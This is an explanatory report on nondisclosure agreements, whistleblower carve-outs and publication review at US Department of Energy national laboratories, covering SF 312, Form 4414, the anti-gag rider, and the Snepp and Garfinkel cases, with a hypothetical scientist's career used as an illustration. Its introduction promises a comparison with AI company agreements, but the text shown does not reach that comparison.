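# Nondisclosure agreements, whistleblower carve-outs and publication review at US national laboratories, compared with AI company agreements

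## What laboratory staff sign and what has to be reviewed

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. Some of their staff design nuclear weapons, and others do related research that is partly secret. Before they see any classified information, they sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. Before they publish in a sensitive field, someone else has to read the manuscript. Since the late 1980s, Congress has barred spending on government NDAs that lack a statement preserving whistleblower rights. Private AI companies also bind their staff to secrecy, under contracts that drew public scrutiny in 2024. Those contracts can be compared with the laboratories' older system, which has published rules.

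The laboratory secrecy agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF 312), binds the signer for life. The anti-gag rider, a provision in the annual appropriations acts, and the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act (WPEA) of 2012 both require a statement, in wording set by Congress, that an agreement does not override whistleblower rights. Publication review checks a manuscript, talk or dataset for classified or otherwise controlled information before release.

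### Who employs the staff

Most laboratory scientists are not federal employees. *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory* (Anderson) reports that contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories and the government runs only the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL). The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the government needed a flexible agreement for plants and laboratories that it owned and outsiders operated, and that agreement became the management and operating contract. The management and operating contractor is the company, university or consortium that runs the laboratory for the department and employs its staff.

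The Department of Energy still defends the contractor model. It argues in *Office of Laboratory Policy* that contractors can hire leading scientists who probably would not work for a government laboratory, and that it can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. Replacing the contractor matters to anyone who signs an agreement there, because their employer can change while their job stays the same. The contracts run for fixed terms, such as UChicago Argonne's new five-year contract to run Argonne National Laboratory from 1 October 2026, reported by Bennet (2026) in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*.

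Contractor employees outnumber federal employees by roughly thirty to one at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counts about 1,800 federal employees overseeing more than 55,000 employees of management and operating contractors. Even the laboratory directors are contractor employees, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2015) ranked the department as the most contractor-dependent civilian agency in the federal government, with about 90 percent of its budget going to contracts and large capital projects.

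A contractor's scientist therefore has obligations to two parties. SF 312, a government form, is an agreement between the signer and the United States, even when a contractor pays the signer's salary. The anti-gag rider is aimed at agreements of that kind. An employment contract, or a confidentiality agreement that the laboratory's operator adds to it, is between the scientist and a private organisation. A separate rule, the contractor confidentiality ban, applies to these private agreements. It stops agencies from contracting with entities whose internal agreements restrict employees from reporting fraud, waste or abuse to investigators.

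The WPEA put the required statement into the part of the law that governs how agencies treat federal personnel, so a federal chemist at NETL and a contractor's chemist at a weapons laboratory can sign the same SF 312 but have different remedies if something is wrong with it. Anyone checking an agreement has to find out who issued it and who employs the person who signed.

The department's own security rules also apply to contractor staff, but indirectly. The department issues them as orders to its offices, and each order binds a contractor once the contract incorporates it, so contracts can lag behind the current orders. The lag is worse than usual in 2026 because the department finished revising or cancelling about 58 directives in August. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), 34 of them were in that laboratory's contract, and local policies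 and training would be aligned in the "coming weeks and months". The Department of Energy's new security order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), replaced eight older ones on 5 August, but any contractor requirements from the older orders that are already in a contract stay in force until the contract is formally changed. The version that applies to an employee is therefore the one in the employer's contract, which may not be the one on the department's website.

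### What makes information controlled

Classified information at the laboratories falls into two main families, and they differ in how a secret comes into being.

National Security Information is classified because an official, called an original classifier, decided that it should be, under an executive order that is currently Executive Order 13526. *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), the Department of Energy's order on classification, requires the original classifier to report the decision within ten working days, along with the reason for it and the level and duration of the classification.

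Restricted Data needs no such decision, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies it by subject. The definition, repeated in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to the nuclear classification rules, covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. If a physicist works out a new fact within the definition, the rules therefore presume it is Restricted Data, even before any official knows of it, until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an initial determination.

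At that point, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires the director to find not only that the subject qualifies but also that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The director may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need, and no one may use the Restricted Data category to hide violations of law or to spare an agency embarrassment. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may also, in writing, classify as Restricted Data information that a private party developed without a government contract.

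Read literally, the statutory definition would cover much of civilian nuclear engineering. The same regulations narrow it with two lists of presumptions. Detailed weapon designs and the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage are presumed to be Restricted Data. Basic science, magnetic fusion and civilian power reactors are presumed to be unclassified, but uranium enrichment is not. These presumptions can be rebutted for a particular fact.

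Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense have jointly removed it from the Restricted Data category after deciding that it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the safeguards for defence information will protect it adequately. They do this so that the armed forces can handle the information under something close to their ordinary rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, both departments must also agree before information about the military use of nuclear weapons can be published, and the President decides if they disagree. As with Restricted Data, but not National Security Information, documents containing Formerly Restricted Data are never declassified automatically with age.

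All of these categories use the same three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rank the damage that disclosure would do. Day to day, derivative classifiers apply them to documents. They are trained and authorised to decide from written guidance whether a document contains classified information. They work only within their own subject and cannot decide the status of new nuclear information that no guide covers. Contractor employees can hold the role, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, so the person who tells a scientist that a paragraph is secret may well work for the same employer.

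An unclassified document may still be restricted from release. The Atomic Energy Act allows the department to control certain sensitive information about nuclear weapons, nuclear facilities and their security, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). A reviewing official decides whether a particular document contains UCNI. The official is appointed in writing for named subject areas and must pass a test again to keep the authority beyond three years.

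Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is much broader. UCOR, a Department of Energy contractor, defines it for its staff as unclassified information that needs safeguarding or limits on dissemination under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. An official who marks a document as CUI is supposed to be able to cite that legal source. UCOR is also an example of the lag in the department's orders. It set 1 September 2026 as the date for moving from the old "Official Use Only" marking to CUI markings, under an order that the department had already superseded on 5 August.

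Export-controlled data is technical information that a person may need a government licence to share with foreigners. The Departments of Commerce and State issue the main export regulations, and the Department of Energy handles some nuclear technology. A conversation with a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. Export-controlled data and UCNI are also categories of CUI.

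### One scientist, from clearance to departure

Joan Pruitt, a hypothetical materials physicist who studies plutonium alloys, takes a job at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos is one of the three weapons laboratories, along with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The National Laboratory Directors' Council (2021) lists Triad National Security, LLC as the operator of Los Alamos, so Triad employs her and she is not a federal employee.

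The first papers a new employee signs come from the laboratory contractor and set the terms of her employment. They commonly include an agreement about inventions and may include confidentiality terms. The contractor confidentiality ban applies to these papers.

Her clearance comes next. Federal rules govern whether she is eligible, but a favourable decision is not enough to let her open a classified file. She must first have an initial security briefing and sign SF 312, as the Department of Energy security order requires of every cleared person. Because she will work with nuclear weapon information, she also needs training on what may be Restricted Data, who has to review it and how to challenge a classification she thinks is wrong. She then has a classification briefing every year. If she later moves to a project that uses sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material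 with extra access controls, she will sign a separate agreement, Form 4414. Certain nuclear weapon data also has further access controls beyond the clearance.

Her employer also has reason to make sure she does all this, because a contractor that breaks the department's rules on safeguarding classified information can face a civil penalty under the Atomic Energy Act.

After a year she drafts her first paper. Half of it reports how a plutonium alloy behaves at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The properties of most plutonium alloys under those conditions are presumed to be unclassified. The other half extends the measurements towards the pressures inside a nuclear explosion. If those results are useful mainly for designing weapons, they are presumed to be Restricted Data. Until someone reviews the draft, she has to mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest level it might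 need.

A manuscript that draws on published work needs the same review, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, because the open literature may contain information that is still classified. A derivative classifier may also classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they make a classified statement.

Pruitt is responsible for getting the paper reviewed. Under the Department of Energy classification order, employees with access to classified information must make sure that anything they write for public release in a classified subject area goes to the laboratory's classification officer, or to a derivative classifier who has been delegated authority for such reviews. Under the order, public release includes giving documents to Congress, which will matter if Pruitt ever has something to report. A manuscript that clears this review may still need a check for UCNI, other kinds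 of CUI and export-controlled data. She might drop the high-pressure half or move it into a classified addendum, and publish the rest.

The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), another of the August orders, makes it policy to release the results of research the department funds to the public in good time, as far as legal, security and privacy requirements allow. The Atomic Energy Act lists the free exchange of scientific ideas among its aims, alongside the protection of Restricted Data. A reviewer who withholds too much is also failing at the job, though the penalties are mostly for releasing too much.

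If the department later gives the Los Alamos contract to another operator and Pruitt stays on her project, her new employer may ask her to sign new employment papers. Her SF 312 would remain in force because Triad was never a party to it.

When Pruitt leaves, she gets a termination briefing on the security duties that continue. The contractor may also have its own exit papers, which are a private agreement separate from her obligations to the government. SF 312 stays in force, and so does the duty to submit material for review. For nuclear information, that duty doesn't depend on her signature, because the regulations apply to anyone who generates or possesses material that might contain Restricted Data and intends to release it. If she writes a memoir twenty years into her retirement, she has to send any chapter describing the high-pressure experiments to the Department of Energy before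 she sends it to a publisher.

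## Reading Standard Form 312 clause by clause

Joan Pruitt has to sign SF 312 before she opens a classified file, and she probably won't have to sign it again. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors how agencies classify information, designed the form so that people could change jobs without signing a new one, according to its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. Colleagues in the same laboratory may therefore have signed different versions. The government last revised the form in 2023, and people who signed in the decade before that have the July 2013 revision, the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, which has twelve numbered paragraphs. The 2023 revision adds a line on publication review, so a signer should check the revision date at the foot of the form before relying on anyone's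 account of it.

Signers cannot negotiate the terms, and ISOO tells agencies not to accept a copy the signer has reworded. Someone who wants time to think should get a reasonable period, confirmed in writing. Signers can normally keep a copy of the signed form. Someone who refuses to sign will not get a clearance, or will lose an existing one, and may then lose a job that depends on it.

### What the signer promises

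Paragraph 1 defines classified information to include unmarked documents and conversation, so Pruitt would breach the agreement if a colleague mentioned a secret weapon dimension at lunch and she repeated it to a friend with no clearance. The definition also covers information classified by statute. ISOO confirms that this includes Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which is a large addition at a weapons laboratory.

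Paragraph 1 also covers information that is not yet classified if it meets the standards for classification and an official is already deciding whether to classify it. If Pruitt sends her high-pressure measurements to the classification officer, she cannot circulate them until the officer decides. Information that someone might decide to classify in future, but that no one is considering now, falls outside the definition.

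In paragraph 2 the signer acknowledges a security briefing, including instruction on how to find out whether another person may receive classified information. In paragraph 3, the central promise, the signer agrees to "never divulge classified information to anyone unless" they have officially verified that the government has authorised the recipient, or they have written permission from the agency that classified the information or last granted the signer's clearance. ISOO makes the holder of the information responsible for confirming the recipient's identity, clearance and "need-to-know", meaning that the recipient needs the information for their official duties.

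Under paragraph 3, a signer who is uncertain whether something is classified must also get confirmation from an authorised official that it is unclassified before disclosing it to anyone outside those two conditions. Because the duty depends on the signer's own uncertainty, it seems to favour people who never consider whether information is classified. ISOO's test for liability removes most of that advantage, because a signer may be liable if they know, or reasonably should know, both that the information is classified or awaiting a decision and that their action could lead to an unauthorised disclosure. They are not liable if there was no basis "other than pure speculation" for thinking the information was classified.

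That test protects signers, but its legal basis has weakened. ISOO originally wrote it into the federal regulation on the form, but the regulation in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Prescribed standard forms*, does not include it. A signer relying on the test today would have to cite ISOO's older rule and guidance, and would need a court to read the agreement the same way.

If a newspaper prints a classified fact, the fact stays classified until the government officially declassifies it. ISOO accepts that merely quoting the public source in the abstract is not a second unauthorised disclosure. However, it is an unauthorised disclosure to confirm that the newspaper was right, or to spread the information further without first checking its status with an authorised official. For example, a weapons physicist who corrects a number in an online discussion gives readers information that the article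 did not.

Under paragraph 7, classified information remains the property of the government or under its control, unless an authorised official or a court finally decides otherwise. The signer must return classified material when an authorised official demands it, when the job ends, or when the job stops requiring access. An earlier version also had signers disclaim any right, interest, title or claim to the information. ISOO deleted that sentence by regulation, including from copies people had already signed.

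Under paragraph 8, the obligations apply while the signer has access to classified information and "at all times thereafter", unless the government releases the signer in writing. Because they apply to classified information, they end for any fact the government declassifies, and a signer may ask for a declassification review. Agencies must keep signed copies for 50 years.

The last few paragraphs add few new duties. Paragraph 9 keeps the rest of the agreement in force if a court strikes out one part, and paragraphs 10 and 11 preserve whistleblower rights. In paragraph 12, the signer confirms that they have read the agreement and had the chance to read the laws it cites. Those laws are long, and few people are likely to read them at a security briefing.

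### What a breach can cost

Under paragraph 4, a signer who breaches the agreement may lose their clearance, any position that requires it, and their employment or other relationship with the agency that granted it. Federal employees may also face reprimand, suspension or demotion. The government cannot discipline Pruitt in those ways, because Triad employs her. According to ISOO, the government can revoke her clearance and stop Triad from using her on classified projects. It can also move to terminate Triad's contract or seek damages under it. A plutonium physicist at Los Alamos who lost her clearance would probably lose her job as well.

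The government can also sue. Paragraph 6 lets it seek any available remedy, including a court order prohibiting disclosure. ISOO also lists suits for damages to compensate the United States and for forfeiture of money or property gained through the disclosure. Paragraph 5 directly supports forfeiture, because the signer assigns to the government all royalties and other payments resulting from a disclosure of classified information in breach of the agreement.

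Paragraph 4 lists the main criminal statutes as a warning. Signing SF 312 does not create new offences, and a person can commit the existing ones without having signed it. ISOO's booklet reprints the statutes, but Congress has since raised some of the penalties.

| Law cited in paragraph 4 | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 641 | Stealing or converting government records or property | 10 years (1 year for low-value property) |
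| 18 U.S.C. 793 | Gathering, passing on, keeping or negligently losing national defence information | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794 | Giving defence information to a foreign government | Life, or death in some cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes and communications intelligence | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 952 | Disclosing diplomatic codes obtained through government employment | 10 years |
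| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Removing classified material without authority and intending to keep it in an unauthorised place | 5 years |
| 50 U.S.C. 783(b) | A government employee passing classified information to a foreign agent | 10 years |
| Intelligence Identities Protection Act | Exposing covert agents | 15 years |

Asterisks on the form mark section 952 and section 783(b) as inapplicable to non-government signers, so neither applies to Pruitt. The list also omits the laws closest to her work, the Atomic Energy Act's offences for disclosing Restricted Data. These carry penalties up to life imprisonment if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A contractor's employee who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorised person without either intent faces only a fine under another section of the Act. Prosecutors could still consider section 793, under which the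 same conduct might carry up to ten years in prison. Paragraph 4 introduces its list with "including", so the omission gives a signer no defence.

### From SF 189 to SF 312

The form descends from National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD 84), an order about leaks that President Reagan signed on 11 March 1983. The directive, published as the White House's *Safeguarding National Security Information* (1983), required everyone with authorised access to classified information to sign a nondisclosure agreement. People with access to sensitive compartmented information had to sign an agreement that also provided for publication review. The Department of Justice had to determine that both agreements would be enforceable in a civil suit. Agencies also had to change their rules so that they could require employees to take polygraph tests in leak investigations.

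By August 1983 the U.S. Department of Justice had drafts of both agreements. The packet it released, *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Nondisclosure Agreement* (1983), contains both forms and letters on their enforceability. The general agreement became Standard Form 189 (SF 189), with a variant, SF 189-A, for employees of private firms.

Congress objected most strongly to the review clause, which would have bound senior officials for life, and the administration suspended that part of the directive in 1984. The suspension had less effect than the clause's critics had hoped. The intelligence agencies had been using an agreement with a review clause since 1981, and more than 240,000 people had signed the 1981 or 1983 version by the end of 1985, according to EBSCO's *National Security Decision Directive 84*. In 1984, authors submitted 21,718 books, articles, speeches and other items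 for review.

Employees objected to SF 189 because it covered "classifiable" information as well as classified information and did not explain the difference. They feared that an official could decide, after an embarrassing fact came out, that it should have been secret, and then punish the person who had disclosed it. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst who had exposed overruns on a military transport plane, refused to sign. The form also prohibited "indirect" disclosure, which some signers read as making them responsible for whatever other people did with unclassified information.

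ISOO replied that it had never meant to protect so much information. By regulation, it replaced the word "classifiable" in paragraph 1 of SF 189 with a test of whether information was already in the process of a classification decision. It also defined an indirect disclosure as one that results from the signer's own knowing, wilful or negligent action. By then employees' organisations had gone to court and Congress had passed the first anti-gag rider.

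SF 312 replaced both versions of SF 189 on 29 September 1988, under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2009). The single new form covered both federal and contractor employees. It dropped the words "classifiable" and "indirect" and added the duty to check when uncertain. People who had signed SF 189 could choose to switch to the new form, and ISOO told agencies to enforce the old forms as if they had the new meaning. Signed copies of SF 189 remain valid in 2026. GAO's *Information Security* put ISOO's cost of introducing SF 312 at about $402,000 up to October 1990, mostly in salaries.

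ISOO maintains that changing the form did not change what information the agreement protects. Still, the critics' reading of SF 189 was a reasonable reading of its text, and an employee deciding whether to speak can rely only on the agreement's wording. A signer today has a much stronger argument that disclosing a fact before an official classifies it does not breach the agreement.

Later revisions have mostly updated the form to match other laws. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2013) says that the new passages in the 2013 revision mainly reflected recent statutes such as the WPEA and imposed no new obligations. The more significant change was that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, took over the form from ISOO. People whose secret work had nothing to do with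 intelligence, including many at Los Alamos, began signing an intelligence official's form. Only the DNI can now let an agency use a different agreement. The 2013 text refers to Executive Order 13526, which ISOO's *Policy Documents* still listed as the governing classification order in August 2026.

### Publication review and Form 4414

According to ISOO's booklet, SF 312 contains no publication review requirement, "explicit or implicit", though ISOO encourages anyone worried about a manuscript to submit it voluntarily. ISOO wrote this long before the 2023 revision, so recent signers should read the form's new line on publication review for themselves. Under the 2013 wording, signers have to ask only when they are uncertain about the classification status of particular information, and they can do that without submitting a whole book.

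Unlike Standard Form 312, Form 4414 contains an express promise to submit writing before showing it to anyone without access to sensitive compartmented information. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* ("prepublication review" is the intelligence agencies' name for publication review) finds that both forms impose much narrower duties than many agencies' own policies do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, for example, has required its staff to submit anything intended for publication that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security.

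| | SF 312 (2013 wording) | Form 4414 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Everyone with access to classified information | People with access to sensitive compartmented information |
| Duty before publishing | Confirm that information is unclassified if uncertain about it | Submit any writing that contains or purports to contain compartmented information, describes activities related to it, or that the author has reason to believe derives from it |
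| Fiction | No separate rule | Expressly included |
| Time for the agency to respond | None stated | 30 working days |
| Payments the signer gives up | Those from disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement | Those from any disclosure or publication in breach of the agreement |
| Duration | Life, unless released in writing | Life, unless released in writing |

The phrase "purports to contain" extends Form 4414's submission requirement to invented material. Under the form, a novelist who makes up a satellite programme and presents it as real compartmented intelligence must submit the work for review.

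A directive of July 2024 told the intelligence agencies to bring future agreements into line with a new common standard within 180 days, so a recent Form 4414 may be worded differently from the one Just Security quotes. Under the directive, authors must submit material that a fully informed person with access might reasonably think contains, or derives from, classified intelligence. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* notes that an agency may require someone with a history of unauthorised disclosures, or of ignoring review requirements, to submit all their unofficial writing related to intelligence.

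Unless Pruitt signs Form 4414, her duty to submit papers comes from the Department of Energy's rules and the nuclear regulations. If she ignores the department's rules, she may lose her clearance or her job, but she has not agreed to give the government her royalties if she fails to submit a paper. The agreement someone signed determines whether they can lose the earnings from a book that reveals no secrets. The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

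### Snepp v. United States

Frank Snepp worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in South Vietnam and was among the last Americans to leave Saigon in 1975. When he joined the agency in 1968, he signed an agreement not to publish anything relating to the agency, its activities or intelligence activities generally without its prior approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, an account of the evacuation in which he accused American officials of abandoning Vietnamese who had worked for them. He did not submit the manuscript to the agency, and the trial court found that he had misled it into thinking he would.

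The government sued Snepp for breach of contract. For the purposes of the case, it conceded that the book contained no classified information, so the dispute was over what he owed for publishing without permission.

Courts had upheld the CIA's power to review manuscripts before the Snepp case. The Cato Institute recounts the case of Victor Marchetti, a former officer who was planning a book on his intelligence work. The CIA obtained an injunction against him, which the appeals court upheld in 1972 but limited to classified material. The government went further against Snepp by seeking the money from his book, which it did not claim contained secrets.

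The trial court ordered Snepp to submit future writing for review and imposed a constructive trust on his earnings from the book. Under a constructive trust, a court treats money that someone gained through a breach of duty as held for the person they wronged, and orders them to hand it over. The appeals court agreed that Snepp had broken a valid contract and kept the order about future writing, but it rejected the trust because it found that he had not exploited any confidential information. The government was left with nominal damages, plus punitive damages if it could prove to a jury that he had deceived the agency.

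The Supreme Court restored the constructive trust by six votes to three. Its unsigned opinion rested on the special trust the CIA had placed in Snepp as well as on his written promise. The majority held that he had breached that trust by bypassing review, whether or not the book contained secrets, because an officer may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would expose a source. It added that foreign services and informants would be less willing to help an agency that could not control what its officers published. It thought nominal damages would deter no one, and that a punitive damages trial might force the government to reveal in court the secrets it was trying to protect. The constructive trust simply required Snepp to "disgorge the benefits of his faithlessness", which already included about $60,000 in advances.

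Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall. He argued that the government had lost nothing it was entitled to keep, because the CIA would have had no right to censor unclassified material if Snepp had submitted the book, and Snepp would have earned the same money from the same text. Stevens compared Snepp's promise to an employer's restriction on a former employee's work, which judges enforce only if it is reasonable, and said the majority had not asked whether the promise was reasonable. He also objected to the procedure. The government had asked the Court to consider the trust only if it agreed to hear Snepp's appeal, but the Court turned Snepp down and still gave the government its remedy, without full briefs or oral argument.

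Much of the later criticism has followed the dissent. The majority dealt with Snepp's free speech rights mainly in a footnote, which is little for a decision supporting lifetime review of what former officials write. The dissent also seems right about cause and effect, because the money came from a book that Snepp had every right to publish after review. The majority's best reply is that a reviewer cannot protect a secret once it is in print, so a penalty that applied only when secrets came out would leave each author free to take the risk.

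That reply holds only if the reviewers act promptly and honestly. Just Security describes the review of *The Room Where It Happened*, the memoir of former national security adviser John Bolton. An experienced reviewer concluded that the manuscript no longer contained classified information, but officials told her not to issue a final decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such reviews began another one. Bolton published anyway. The government sued for his profits in 2020 and dropped the case the following year. An author in that position must either wait indefinitely or risk losing everything the book earns, and has few legal arguments under *Snepp*.

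Courts still use this remedy. In 2019 a federal court applied *Snepp* to Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents on US surveillance, because he had published his memoir and given paid speeches without submitting them for the review required by his agreements with the CIA and the National Security Agency. The court later entered judgment against him for more than $5 million.

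### Who keeps the royalties

Suppose a retired laboratory scientist who signed the 2013 version of SF 312 publishes a memoir in twelve chapters of equal length without submitting it to anyone for review before publication. She earns $60,000 in royalties from 20,000 copies at $3 each, and a magazine pays her $15,000 to print one chapter, for a total of $75,000.

If the memoir contains no classified information and SF 312 is the only agreement she signed, she keeps the $75,000. Paragraph 5 assigns to the government payments from "any disclosure, publication, or revelation of classified information", and there has been none. The assignment would not apply even if she had breached paragraph 3 by failing to check a passage she had doubts about. The government might ask a court for a constructive trust instead, but it would have a harder case than it had against Snepp, who had promised to get approval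 for everything he published about intelligence.

The result changes if she also signed Form 4414 and the memoir describes a compartmented project. She should have submitted it for review, and publishing it without review breaches Form 4414 even if nothing in it is classified. That form's assignment clause covers payments from "any disclosure, publication, or revelation not consistent with the terms of this Agreement" and, unlike the clause in Standard Form 312, is not limited to classified information. The government can claim the full $75,000 under Form 4414's clause, and *Snepp* would support a constructive trust over the same money.

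Now suppose that she signed only SF 312, and that the chapter in the magazine reveals classified test results. She has breached the agreement, so the government can claim any money that resulted from the disclosure. That clearly includes the $15,000 magazine fee, but the form has no method for dividing the book royalties. Her lawyer would argue for one chapter's share, $60,000 divided by twelve, or $5,000, for a total of $20,000. The government would argue that people bought the book for its revelation, and claim all $75,000.

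| The unsubmitted memoir | Agreements signed | Agreement whose breach triggers forfeiture | Amount at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classified information | SF 312 | None | $0 |
| No classified information, but describes a compartmented project | SF 312 and Form 4414 | Form 4414 | $75,000 |
| One chapter with classified test results, no compartmented information | SF 312 | SF 312 | $20,000 to $75,000 |

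These amounts cover only her earnings. In the last case she could also face a suit for damages, and prosecution.

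## Checking a government agreement for the required whistleblower statement

If Joan Pruitt signed the 2013 version of SF 312, the required statement is in paragraph 10. Other government agreements may put it anywhere or leave it out, so she needs to recognise the wording. Congress wrote the statement as two sentences. The *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (Public Law 119-75) contains the current version, in Division E, section 743. The table lists the main phrases in order, and all but the last come from the first sentence.

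| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "consistent with and do not supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" | The agreement leaves the other laws as they are |
| "employee obligations, rights, or liabilities created by existing statute or Executive order" | Duties and penalties survive along with rights |
| "(1) classified information" | The secrecy rules still apply |
| "(2) communications to Congress" | The agreement does not change the law on what employees may tell Congress |
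| "(3) the reporting to an Inspector General or the Office of Special Counsel" | The agreement does not change the law on reporting lawbreaking, mismanagement, abuses of authority, grossly wasteful spending, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| "(4) any other whistleblower protection" | Protections that the first three items miss also survive |
| "incorporated into this agreement and are controlling" | The relevant laws and orders become part of the contract and override any clause that conflicts with them |

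An inspector general is an agency's own watchdog. The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. It is unrelated to the special counsels who run criminal investigations.

The statement creates no new rights. It preserves what other laws already provide, so a report that no law protects remains unprotected. Its list of subjects is also a poor guide to what is safe to report. For example, item 3 mentions "mismanagement", but the main statute against retaliation covers only "gross mismanagement". Checking that an agreement meets the requirement doesn't establish which reports the law protects or who may receive them.

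Congress requires the wording because signers may not know about the other laws. The Office of Special Counsel warned in *OSC's Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (2017) that without this language, employees may "erroneously believe" an agreement restricts them more than it does. A scientist who has just promised lifetime secrecy and read a page of criminal statutes could easily make that mistake.

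### How the anti-gag rider works

An appropriations act lets agencies spend money, and a rider sets a condition on that spending. The anti-gag rider bars agencies from using appropriated funds to "implement or enforce" SF 312, Form 4414 or any other nondisclosure policy, form or agreement that lacks the statement.

The rider does not void a defective agreement, so the agency could enforce it later if Congress dropped the rider. Until then, the agency can do almost nothing with the agreement, because the rider bars spending government money on it. That includes the money that pays a security officer to hand out the form, an official to suspend a clearance for breach of it, or a lawyer to sue for the signer's royalties.

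A missing statement is no defence to a criminal charge, because the secrecy offences do not depend on the agreement.

The rider covers funds in "this or any other Act". Section 743 is in the part of the 2026 Act that funds the Treasury and a group of smaller agencies, and under section 3 of the same Act, "this Act" means only the division in which the words appear. The words "or any other Act" extend the rider to the money that pays for security offices throughout the government, including at the Department of Energy, whose main funding comes from separate legislation.

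Signers get much less help with enforcing the rider. It contains no complaint procedure, no penalty for an official who ignores it and no compensation for signers. If an agency tries to enforce the agreement, the signer could raise the rider as a defence or ask a court to order the agency to stop. The first request for such an order came within two months of the rider's enactment.

### The first rider and the Garfinkel case

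Congress passed the first version on 22 December 1987, as section 630 of an appropriations act for fiscal 1988. It had no required statement. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Appellees*, written for the Supreme Court, Congress added it at the last minute to a 450-page spending bill. It barred spending on SF 189, on Form 4193 (the agreement for sensitive compartmented information at the time) and on any other nondisclosure policy or agreement that did any of the following:

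- covered information other than what was marked as classified, or what the employee knew to be classified or in the process of a classification decision
- contained the word "classifiable"
- obstructed anyone's right to communicate with members of Congress
- interfered with Congress's right to obtain executive branch information securely under its own rules
- imposed obligations or used remedies inconsistent with statute

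ISOO had published its narrower definition of "classifiable" the day before the rider passed. After the vote, ISOO's director, Steven Garfinkel, suspended SF 189 and told agencies that employees could cancel any copy signed after 22 December. The intelligence agencies kept using Form 4193 and promised in an addendum to apply it consistently with the new law. In March 1988 they replaced it with Form 4355, which dropped the disputed word "classifiable".

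The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, did not think an addendum was enough and sued on 19 February 1988, together with seven members of Congress. The Justice Department's *Motion to Dismiss* (1988) names the members as Senators Grassley, Pryor and Proxmire and Representatives Brooks, Boxer, Schroeder and Sikorski. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the State Department from requiring Form 4193 and to make agencies treat copies signed since December as void. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Disclosure Form Ban Broken, Suit Charges* reported the accusation that the administration was still making employees sign despite Congress's one-year moratorium. The court joined the case to two earlier suits by federal employees' unions.

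On 27 May 1988, Judge Oliver Gasch ruled against the plaintiffs because he found the rider itself unconstitutional. He assumed, without deciding, that the forms violated the rider, because the intelligence agencies had gone on using Form 4193. In his view, the rider "impermissibly restricts the President's power to fulfill obligations imposed upon him" by the Constitution. He objected most to the last three conditions, including the two about Congress's access to information. He based the ruling on the separation of powers, finding that Congress had taken over a function that belongs to the President.

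The Justice Department defended the ruling in the Supreme Court. It argued that the first condition, which protected employees who did not know that information was classified, would stop the President from guarding against careless disclosures. It also argued that the President would lose control of who received secrets if the conditions about Congress let any employee choose to take them to a member. The second argument is stronger, because an employee who is careless with secrets can still lose a clearance under the executive order on classification, whatever the agreement provides, while nothing would undo a disclosure to Congress. But that argument depends on reading the rider as broadly as possible, and no court had yet decided whether that reading was required.

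Congress passed an identical rider for fiscal 1989, section 619, despite Gasch's ruling. In July 1988 Gasch also decided the unions' separate free speech claim. He found the word "classifiable" unconstitutionally vague but accepted that ISOO's definition would cure the problem, and he ordered the government to tell employees about that definition. The government then removed the word from the forms and notified current employees individually.

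That left the Supreme Court with less to decide. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), decided on 18 April, the justices held that the dispute was moot for current employees who had received the notice. They sent three other matters back to Gasch:

- whether former employees were entitled to individual notice
- whether the plaintiffs could change their complaint to attack the new definition
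- whether the claim about Congress was ready for a court at all, since nobody had shown them an employee whom the government had stopped from going to Congress

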